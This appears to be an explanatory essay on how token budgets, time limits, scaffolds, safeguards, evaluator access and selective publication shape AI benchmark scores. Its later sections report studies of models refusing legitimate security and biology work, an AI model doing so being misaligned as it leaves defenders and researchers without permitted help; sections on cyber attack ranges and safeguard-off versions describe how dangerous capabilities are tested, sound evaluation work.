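*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates such endings for Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that AI systems carry out by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark's scoring program also grades runs that exceed their time limit, and 11.8% of those passed because the system had completed the task but had not yet stopped. If the system had also completed the task in one of the five capped runs in the example above, the lowest possible success rate would be 40%.

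In Buchanan and colleagues' data, about 27% of trials ended in infrastructure failures, such as crashed test computers or interruptions at the company supplying the model. The researchers excluded these trials from their analysis of failures. This does no harm if the infrastructure failures are random, but a four-hour run is more likely to hit an outage than a ten-minute one, so excluding these trials may remove too many long runs. Rerunning them avoids this problem.

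A larger budget cannot fix faulty scoring. On one Terminal-Bench task, the average pass rate was 5% because the tests rejected valid solutions. After the maintainers corrected the tests, the rate rose to 80%.

Readers of published scores can rarely tell whether a model failed a task or its run was cut short. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, collected 61 model reports, leaderboards and papers that describe evaluations. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit, and 56% did not give the number of attempts per task.

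### Why a wrong answer is not a censored result

Statistical survival methods handle data in which some cases are unfinished when observation stops. They were developed for questions such as how long patients live after treatment, and they can also estimate how many tokens a system needs to succeed. They require the stopping point to be unrelated to how each run would have continued.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, state this condition for AI systems: given the task, when the outcome would be settled must be independent of when the run is stopped. A fixed cap on steps or compute meets this condition because the evaluator sets the cap before the run begins, but a monitor that stops runs when they seem likely to fail violates it.

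With a fixed cap of 2 million tokens, runs that reach the cap are typical of all runs still unfinished at that point, so an analyst can treat them as censored. The analyst cannot simply drop them, because the quick runs have already ended and those that remain are not typical of runs in general.

When a system submits a wrong answer, its own action ends the run, and a larger budget would not have let it solve the task in that attempt. The same is true when it submits an answer in a format that the task did not allow. Counting these runs as censored means assuming that they would otherwise have continued with the same chance of success as the others.

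The ten runs show how this inflates the result. Suppose the three successes came at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.8 million tokens, and the wrong answers at 0.6 and 1.2 million. The standard survival method, known as Kaplan–Meier, tracks the share of runs that have not yet succeeded. At each success, it multiplies that share by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not succeed at that moment. If the analyst treats the wrong answers as censored, ten runs remain at the first success, eight at the second and six at the third:

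9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 = 0.656

The estimated success rate by 2 million tokens is therefore 34%, although only 30% of the runs succeeded. The error is small because only two runs ended in wrong answers. If nine runs had ended in wrong answers and the tenth had then succeeded, the same calculation would give 100%. The analyst should instead keep wrong answers in the data as permanent failures, which gives 30% in the original example.

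Survival methods are most useful when different runs had different caps, because they combine information from all the runs. If every run had the same cap, the estimate at any smaller budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget. No run was observed past the cap, so any estimate there depends on an assumed curve. Some runs would never succeed, so the curve need not reach 100%.

### Continuing runs and plotting the results

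The direct way to narrow the range is to let capped runs continue. This can be expensive, but the evaluator doesn't have to continue all of them. Suppose a larger test has 100 runs, of which 30 succeed, 20 end in wrong answers and 50 reach the cap. The evaluator picks 10 of the 50 at random and lets them continue to 10 million tokens. Four succeed, three end in wrong answers and three remain unfinished.

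Each capped run had a 1 in 5 chance of being picked, so each picked run represents five capped runs. The four successes represent about 20 of the 50 capped runs, which raises the estimated success rate from 30% to 50%. The three unfinished runs represent about 15 more, so the upper limit falls from 80% to 65%. Because these estimates rest on only ten runs, the true success rate among the capped runs could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. An evaluator who needs a precise figure would have to continue more of them.

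Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, use the same weighting to predict an upper limit on the steps a system will need for a task, aiming for the true number to stay below it in, say, 90% of cases. Counting every censored run as having exceeded its predicted limit makes the limits too high, while ignoring the censored runs' hidden errors makes them too low. Choosing at random which runs to continue, with known probabilities, removes this bias on average.

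With larger budgets, the evaluator can plot the success rate against tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues record the point at which each run first achieves its final score, so one long run also gives the result for every smaller budget. At t tokens, the curve shows the share of runs that have succeeded. For the ten runs above, it rises to 10% at 0.5 million tokens, 20% at 1 million and 30% at 1.8 million. If the scaffold tells the system how much budget it has left, the system may work differently under a small budget, so the evaluator should check smaller budgets separately.

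To judge whether the curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope g is the current gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The paper calls the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. A system that scores 48% at 5 million tokens and 50% at 10 million has g = 2/log₁₀(2), or about 6.6, so its score is still rising.

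One or two late successes can change the result of the test. For g to be below 1, the second half of the budget must add less than 0.3 percentage points. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two late successes add 0.4 points. With 12 tasks and five runs each, a single late success adds 1.7 points. Evaluators should therefore report the number of late successes as well as the slope.

The share of runs still unfinished at the cap also matters. If the curve is flat and 2% of runs are unfinished, more budget can add at most 2 percentage points. If 40% are unfinished, a flat curve is weaker evidence that more budget wouldn't help, because many runs could still succeed.

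### What larger budgets changed in AISI's tests

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. All six used the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the context window began to fill.

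The systems could submit many answers in one run. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Each task had five runs in each condition. To avoid endless repetition, the scaffold also ended a run once a separate language model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

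The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the larger one. Where published budgets vary, it uses the largest as the usual budget. The last column covers the runs without feedback.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tokens per run | Average gain in points | Runs that exhausted the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 5.8% |
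| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work through typed commands | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 34.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is small partly because the comparison starts from 7.3 million tokens. That figure corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A third of the Terminal-Bench runs without feedback were still unfinished at 10 million tokens, so it is unknown whether they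 would have succeeded with more.

On HealthBench, all six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. Almost all the runs ended well short of the 10 million token cap because the systems kept giving equivalent answers. The result therefore shows that these systems soon stopped improving when left to revise their own answers, but not what they would have done with 10 million tokens of productive work.

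When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total token budget among ten independent attempts and counted the best, the share of HealthBench tasks on which a model passed their threshold rose from 50% to 78%. The share rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where some of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Counting the best of ten assumes that someone can recognise the best answer. A plateau is therefore specific to one scaffold and one way of using the budget.

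Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues call a task unlocked if a model solves it in at least two runs. Newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, solved unlocked tasks more consistently on five, and used significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four.

### Cyber tasks and The Last Ones

The effect of the budget is clearest in AISI's tests of hacking ability. In capture-the-flag tasks, the AI must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to obtain hidden text. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that the AI solved about 8% of AISI's roughly 70 tasks (five or six) only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate increased by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI notes that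 it ran too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

Token budgets cut off long tasks first. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any AI system had needed to solve it. Each doubling of human time multiplied the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. Tasks varied considerably around this trend, but if it holds, a token cap shortens the measured time horizon, because it stops the system before it can finish the tasks that would show a longer one.

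AISI estimates that the most capable models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase in budget lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the suite is 12 hours long and that only six tasks take eight hours or more. If the suite has not changed, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. The 2-hour figure may describe the fitted trend across models rather than the best single model. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the sevenfold increase is a rough estimate.

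AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing longer attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI now estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from 14 hours in its earlier study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. That study compared seven models, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau.

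Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no complete attacks, and a reader might have concluded that no model was capable of one.

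The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100 million token limit, so its results are a lower bound on what it could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version levelled off before the limit, when it was completing a high average number of steps, but not all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tested on this range, also levelled off, but at a low number of steps. Flat curves can have different causes, so evaluators have to look at a curve's height as well as its slope.

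### Time limits and scaffolds

Time limits can produce the same errors as token limits. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. More than half of the failed trials had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The researchers then gave some of these systems up to 32 times as long. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic scaffold. The extra time closed that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The gaps under the standard limits were mostly due to Codex being faster, but a reader could easily have mistaken them for a difference in what the model could do.

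At the largest time limit, few runs of most systems still timed out, and the tasks left unsolved were real failures of those models with those scaffolds. The exceptions were small Qwen models, which still ran out of time.

A time limit can be too short for a known correct solution. The original task authors set limits based on the time, memory and processors they had used themselves, and some left no slack. Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits for those tasks, generally to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. They preferred this general rule because tuning the limits task by task would have required repeated tests and another subjective choice.

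Low scores can have causes other than tight limits. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks from 55 fields. They allowed five hours per run, and only 3.8% of runs timed out, yet the best system fully completed 24% of the tasks. Counting every timeout as a success would raise the average pass rate by at most 3.8 points. They attributed about three quarters of one system's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach.

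The scaffold still mattered on that benchmark. With GPT-5.5, pass rates ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five scaffolds, and with Claude Opus 4.7 they ranged from 13.2% to 20.4% across the three scaffolds Sun and colleagues compared. Across their tests, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold.

Missing tools can also lower a score without showing up in the time record. The developer Z.ai found that some Terminal-Bench tasks lacked a standard program that Claude Code needed to run. Buchanan and colleagues report that a set of repairs to the test environment, including a fix for this problem, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should therefore vary the scaffold as well as the budget, while one judging a finished product should use the product's own scaffold.

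### Feedback that users may not have

Larger budgets may help partly because the tests give the system feedback on whether its answers are right, which a person asking an open question usually cannot do. In AISI's comparison, feedback hardly mattered on FrontierMath, where the larger budget added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so a user who could not check the answers would lose about half of that gain.

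The condition without feedback was also somewhat generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the system later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. They did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, where systems tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it. The score of the last answer is the better guide to ordinary use.

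All of the cyber runs in the study included feedback, so they can't be compared with cyber runs without it. Feedback is more realistic in cyber tasks, though, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt to break into a computer worked. Programmers can likewise run tests. Evaluators should allow the feedback that the work normally provides and separately report any result that depended on additional feedback.

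### Budgets beyond ordinary use

Most people will never spend 50 million tokens on one question, so a large-budget score overstates what ordinary customers will get. But 50 million tokens can be cheap for someone with a serious purpose. AISI's runs with that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, and token prices tend to fall.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose that, of the ten runs, the five finished ones cost $1 each and the five capped ones $2 each. The total is $15 for three successes, or $5 per success. Suppose the evaluator then raises the cap to $10 a run, and two of the five capped runs succeed at $6 each while the other three use the full $10. The total is now $47 for five successes, or $9.40 per success.

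The lower cap costs less per success, but it misses two of the five successes. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which suits a business deciding whether to automate a job. Someone assessing a dangerous capability should also look at higher budgets, because an attacker may be willing to pay $9.40, or much more, for a success that a cheaper run would not have produced. With the full curve, each reader can find the budget that matches their case.

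### Comparing models across years

A fixed token cap makes it easier to compare old and new models, and AISI keeps one for this reason. When it estimates cyber time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It says that without the cap, the best models succeed too often for it to calculate their horizons. The horizons it reports therefore measure performance within 2.5 million tokens.

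The trend in horizons also depends on the token budget. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It later found that, among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models gained more from the larger budget. If the 4.7-month figure applied to those models, the steeper trend would mean a doubling time of about 2.9 months. The exact difference is uncertain because some of the horizons at 50 million tokens are close to or longer than the longest tasks.

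An evaluator can keep the old cap for continuity and add a second series with a much larger cap. Older models must be in both series, or the change in budget will look like progress in the models. McFadyen and colleagues likewise recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets over a wide range.

### Runs that fill the context window

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues against excluding runs that were cut short, though excluding them may seem fairer to the system than counting them as failures. Nine models each made one attempt at 178 real requests from users of the company K-Dense's scientific assistant, and three language models graded the results. Of the 1,602 runs, 1,354 ended normally. Most of the others filled the context window, and a few ended in an error or in the middle of using a tool.

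None of the runs that ended abnormally satisfied a majority of the graders. The overall success rate is 40.1% if these runs count as failures and 47.4% if they are left out. Leaving them out would mainly help weak systems, because two of the three lowest-ranked models cut short more than half of their runs, while two other models never did so. Brueckner and colleagues are therefore right that dropping these runs distorts the ranking.

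Some of these 248 runs might have succeeded under better conditions. If all of them had, the overall success rate would have been 55.6% instead of 40.1%. The true figure is probably nearer 40.1%. For seven of the nine models, longer runs tended to score lower, which suggests that many of the long runs were stuck. Muse Spark 1.2 was cut short on 52.8% of its runs, compared with 0% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which has a context window of the same size. Muse Spark used up its window much faster, and the graders often noted that it was using tools unproductively.

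Whether these endings count as failures depends on what the evaluator is judging. A laboratory choosing an assistant with this scaffold should count them, because its staff would receive no usable work. Someone asking what Muse Spark could do with a better scaffold should treat the runs as censored and repeat them with a scaffold that summarises earlier work. Either way, the report should give each model's number of unfinished runs beside its score.

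## Checking which version of a system evaluators were allowed to test

A run can also end in a refusal, and a larger budget does not prevent this. Developers usually sell a model with safeguards, such as trained refusals and classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers). A developer may also keep a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse. The two versions can score very differently on the same test, so readers need to know which one the evaluators used.

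### Matching the version to the question

Suppose evaluators ask a model 100 questions about dangerous pathogens. The version on sale answers 10 correctly and refuses most of the others. With the safeguards off, it answers 70 correctly. A regulator who wants to know what ordinary users can learn from the model needs the first figure. The second shows what an attacker could learn if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model.

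From the first figure alone, a reader cannot tell this model from a weak one that has no safeguards and also answers 10 correctly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers who report only results with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if the safeguards failed. If developers publish only the second figure, readers may make the opposite error and think that every customer can get those 70 answers.

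| Question | Version to test |
|---|---|
| What can an ordinary customer get? | The product on sale, with its usual safeguards |
| What can an approved researcher get? | The version offered to approved researchers |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | The helpful-only version, with classifiers off |
| How much do the safeguards hold back? | Both the product on sale and the version without safeguards |

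The same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customer groups. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends a separate report on safeguards for each major way a developer offers the model.

Safeguards also change after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that, over three months, refusals of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell for GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators who test a model with its safeguards on therefore need to report the test date as well as the model name.

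### When a refusal counts as a failure

Suppose a system refuses 50 of 100 biology tasks and succeeds at 40 of the 50 it attempts. It scores 40% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures and 80% if the evaluator drops them. Had it attempted all 100 tasks, it could have scored anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how many of the 50 refused tasks it would have completed.

As with unfinished runs, dropping the refused tasks is fair only if they resemble the remaining tasks, and they may not, because systems refuse some subjects more than others. The evaluator can narrow the range by running the refused tasks on a version without safeguards.

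Refusals can reverse a capability ranking. On a DNA fragment design task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each refused more than half of the attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused none. If every refusal scored zero, the first three models would average below 50% on this task, and Claude Sonnet 4 could outrank them despite being less capable.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on biology tasks. The model suppliers' filters blocked so many requests that the model worked on the task in only a fraction of the runs. The results from those runs cover only requests that the filters let through.

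Evaluators should therefore record refusals by the model, blocks by a filter, failed attempts and successes separately. Using a helpful-only version addresses the refusals, and switching off the classifiers addresses the blocks. Some refusals are also hard to recognise. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of cybersecurity requests, counted flat refusals, replies that deflected the request, and generic advice with no usable detail. A grader who looked only for correct answers would mark all three as wrong and might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

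### How often models refuse legitimate work

Published benchmarks suggest that most current models answer nearly all harmless biology questions. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 questions, written by 15 experts. Models should refuse to answer 249 of these for anyone. Another 149 concern research that could help or harm, and models should answer them only for verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, though some are close to dangerous subjects.

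SecureBio tested 52 models. On questions that models should not answer for a member of the public, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Many models answered every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. Most wrong refusals involved questions close to a dangerous subject. *BioTIER* (2026), the accompanying paper, concludes that stronger refusals in dangerous areas need not prevent models from answering broader biology questions.

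The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent results for 13 models. Beam scored 64.6% on the questions that models should refuse, the second-highest score, and responded as expected to 97.2% of the harmless ones, compared with between 97.7% and 100% for the other models. The figures for Beam are the developer's own.

BioTIER's high scores on harmless questions do not rule out refusals when a model is asked to carry out research tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found significant refusal rates on routine biology tasks, with wide variation between suppliers. A student may therefore get nearly every question answered while a laboratory that delegates whole tasks to the same model runs into refusals.

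Models can also frequently refuse legitimate security work. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from defenders in a US competition where student teams protect computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

The refusal rate varied widely by task, which an average over all defensive work would hide. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help in securing a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to analyse logs. The models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones. A program identified refusals by their wording, and the total includes the vague answers described above.

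A refusal rate on its own can also make a model look safer than it is. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research requests, uses Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and one that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0.

Suppose two models each receive 100 dangerous and 100 harmless requests. The first refuses 60 of the dangerous ones and 40 of the harmless ones, and the second refuses 55 and 5. The first has the higher overall refusal rate, 50% compared with 30%, but its J is only 0.20, compared with 0.50 for the second, which is much better at telling the two kinds of request apart. But J weights both kinds of error equally, so the two separate rates are more useful to someone who considers a dangerous answer far worse than a wrong refusal.

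### Access for vetted researchers

Whether a refusal is a mistake can depend on who is asking. BioTIER has 149 questions for verified researchers, 27% of the benchmark. Refusing to answer them is correct when a member of the public asks, but it denies a vaccine researcher legitimate help.

GovAI recommends trusted-access programmes, in which developers vet researchers and then relax some restrictions for them in exchange for extra oversight. These programmes check a person's identity outside the conversation, which provides much stronger evidence than a claim made in a prompt, because an attacker can make the same claim. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8% of requests in which students indicated that their work was authorised or part of the competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests.

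A test of the public version can understate what approved researchers can do with the system. A good safety record among those researchers does not show that the public version is safe, because the public has different access and different intentions. If a developer offers both versions, evaluators should test both.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators can test only the versions a developer gives them, and what they learn also depends on how much of the model's inner workings they can see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

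With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the replies. They may also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The developer may let them use the helpful-only version and switch off the classifiers, so black-box access does not always mean testing with safeguards on.

Grey-box access lets evaluators see part of a system's internals. They may see log-probabilities, which express the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, or some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They may also see the classifiers' decisions and fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data).

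Log-probabilities can make an estimate more precise. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks ten times gets three right answers on average, but the standard error is 14 percentage points, so getting one or five would not be surprising. If the answer is a single token, the evaluator can get the 30% directly from its log-probability.

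White-box access lets evaluators read and change the model's activations and see its gradients, which show how small changes to the model's internal numbers would affect a chosen measure of its output. They can also fine-tune the model towards a goal they define and inspect the classifiers separately. With this access, researchers studying models whose parameters anyone can download have found harmful behaviours that questioning alone missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

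### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model as a second dimension, which covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. The system prompt, standing instructions that a developer adds to each conversation, may forbid certain answers. An evaluator who has not seen it could wrongly conclude that the model is unable to give them.

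Developers share varying amounts of detail about their internal tests. A developer might only confirm that its results do not contradict the evaluators' findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. It might instead explain its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. Evaluators can check the developer's conclusions themselves only if they have the full reports and transcripts.

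Time is the third dimension. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tests and basic prompts but usually cannot design new tests, build suitable scaffolds or repeat failed runs.

Evaluators can considerably underestimate a model if the version they test lacks good prompts, tools and scaffolds. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which improving these raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

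Access to the model, time and information can partly substitute for one another. Access to log-probabilities saves time because evaluators need fewer samples, but even complete information about the training data may not reveal a hidden behaviour that shows up only in the model's internals. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so three days of white-box access may add little.

### What each access level supports

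Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What evaluators can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with chain of thought, helpful-only version and classifiers that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, topics in the training data, outline of internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
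| AL2 | Log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, fine-tuning, classifier responses | Settings used in the product, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of capability and of how well safeguards work |
| AL3 | All internals, custom fine-tuning, full access to classifiers | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate estimates, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

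They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. They also say that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to repeat tests or design new ones. This is puzzling because AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days, so the two levels must differ mainly in access and information.

A one-week test of the public version falls well short of even AL1. It may still find a serious problem, but finding none would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

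### The case for wider access and the developers' concerns

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access reduces errors in both directions. Evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities because they can use stronger methods and avoid mistaking a refusal for inability. They are also less likely to exaggerate a capability because, with more time, they can repeat a test to find out whether a system that produced one alarming success would succeed 5% of the time or 95% of the time.

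The paper cites experiments for the first effect but supports the second only with this kind of reasoning. Both effects also depend on the evaluators' skill. Deeper access lets a team find more, but the team can still design a test badly.

Developers worry about security. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and information about the model's classifiers could help attackers if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry technical knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally.

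The developer's employees also have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often while preparing a release. A longer test may delay the release, and the developer may change the model during the test, so that the evaluators' version differs from the one that goes on sale.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with measures common in other industries. Evaluators can work in a supervised room or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. The developer can use temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements, and appoint one person to coordinate the work. They conclude that the leading companies could already achieve AL2.

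This addresses the security concern better than the staffing one, because staff have to run all these protections. Tools that would allow deeper access without exposing secrets also remain too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models. The effort is easier to justify for a model that might have dangerous new abilities than for a minor update, so an evaluation report should explain why the access was enough for the decision being made.

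### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, applies to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

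Developers who sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions. The second is for a developer that searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

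Evaluators must have adequate access, information, time and computing power. Access includes, where appropriate, the model's internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also need engineering support to fix software faults and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests. Charnock and colleagues read this as a minimum, which is stricter than the Code's wording.

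After release, developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for a similarly safe model also applies. Developers cannot normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, and they cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

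Developers also send a report to the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers bring out the model's full capabilities. It must also describe the access evaluators had and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave much to judgement. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods, but they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. A statement that an evaluation complied with the Code therefore does not show which version the evaluators tested or how deeply they could examine it.

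### Publishing the best of several scores

Even a test of the right version can mislead if the developer chooses which results to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The effect of this selection on a score is easiest to calculate for a public leaderboard.

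On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, taking account of each opponent's strength. A model that leads another by 15 points should win about 52% of their comparisons, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 2 million comparisons and found that some developers privately tested several variants before releasing one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. According to the paper's conference version, it then made one public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

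Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1200 and a standard error of 10 points. Some will score above 1200 by luck and others below. The highest score will be above 1200 unless all ten fall below it, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero:

1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

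The published score, the best of ten, would therefore average about 1215 for a model whose true score is 1200. The excess would be about 6 points with two variants and 20 points with 27. The usual margin of error does not allow for this. A range of about 20 points either way contains the true score 95% of the time for a single variant, but only 78% for the best of ten.

If the variants really differ, choosing the highest score also helps the developer find a better model. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, equal to that of the measurement error. The highest-scoring of ten variants then scores about 22 points above the average, half from a real advantage and half from luck.

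Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to the leaderboard. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied correctly that this difference was within the normal margin of error. The margins imply a standard error of roughly 10 points, as in the example. But a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit from the error.

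The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the same formula applies to all three figures, they imply spreads of about 27, 65 and 5 points. The two larger estimates therefore assume that the variants differ much more than measurement error alone would explain, in which case part of the gain would be real.

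Arena also says that new votes soon remove the bias. New votes don't share the luck that helped the model get chosen, but combining them with the old votes reduces the bias only gradually. If a model is chosen based on 2,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more, about half of the bias remains in the combined score. Excluding the votes used to choose the model removes all of it. If more than ten models had been in private testing at once, Arena planned to mark scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

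Arena denies favouring large companies. It says any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work. The paper discloses that Cohere competes on the leaderboard. But giving every developer the same permission does not remove the bias, because those who test more variants still gain more from luck.

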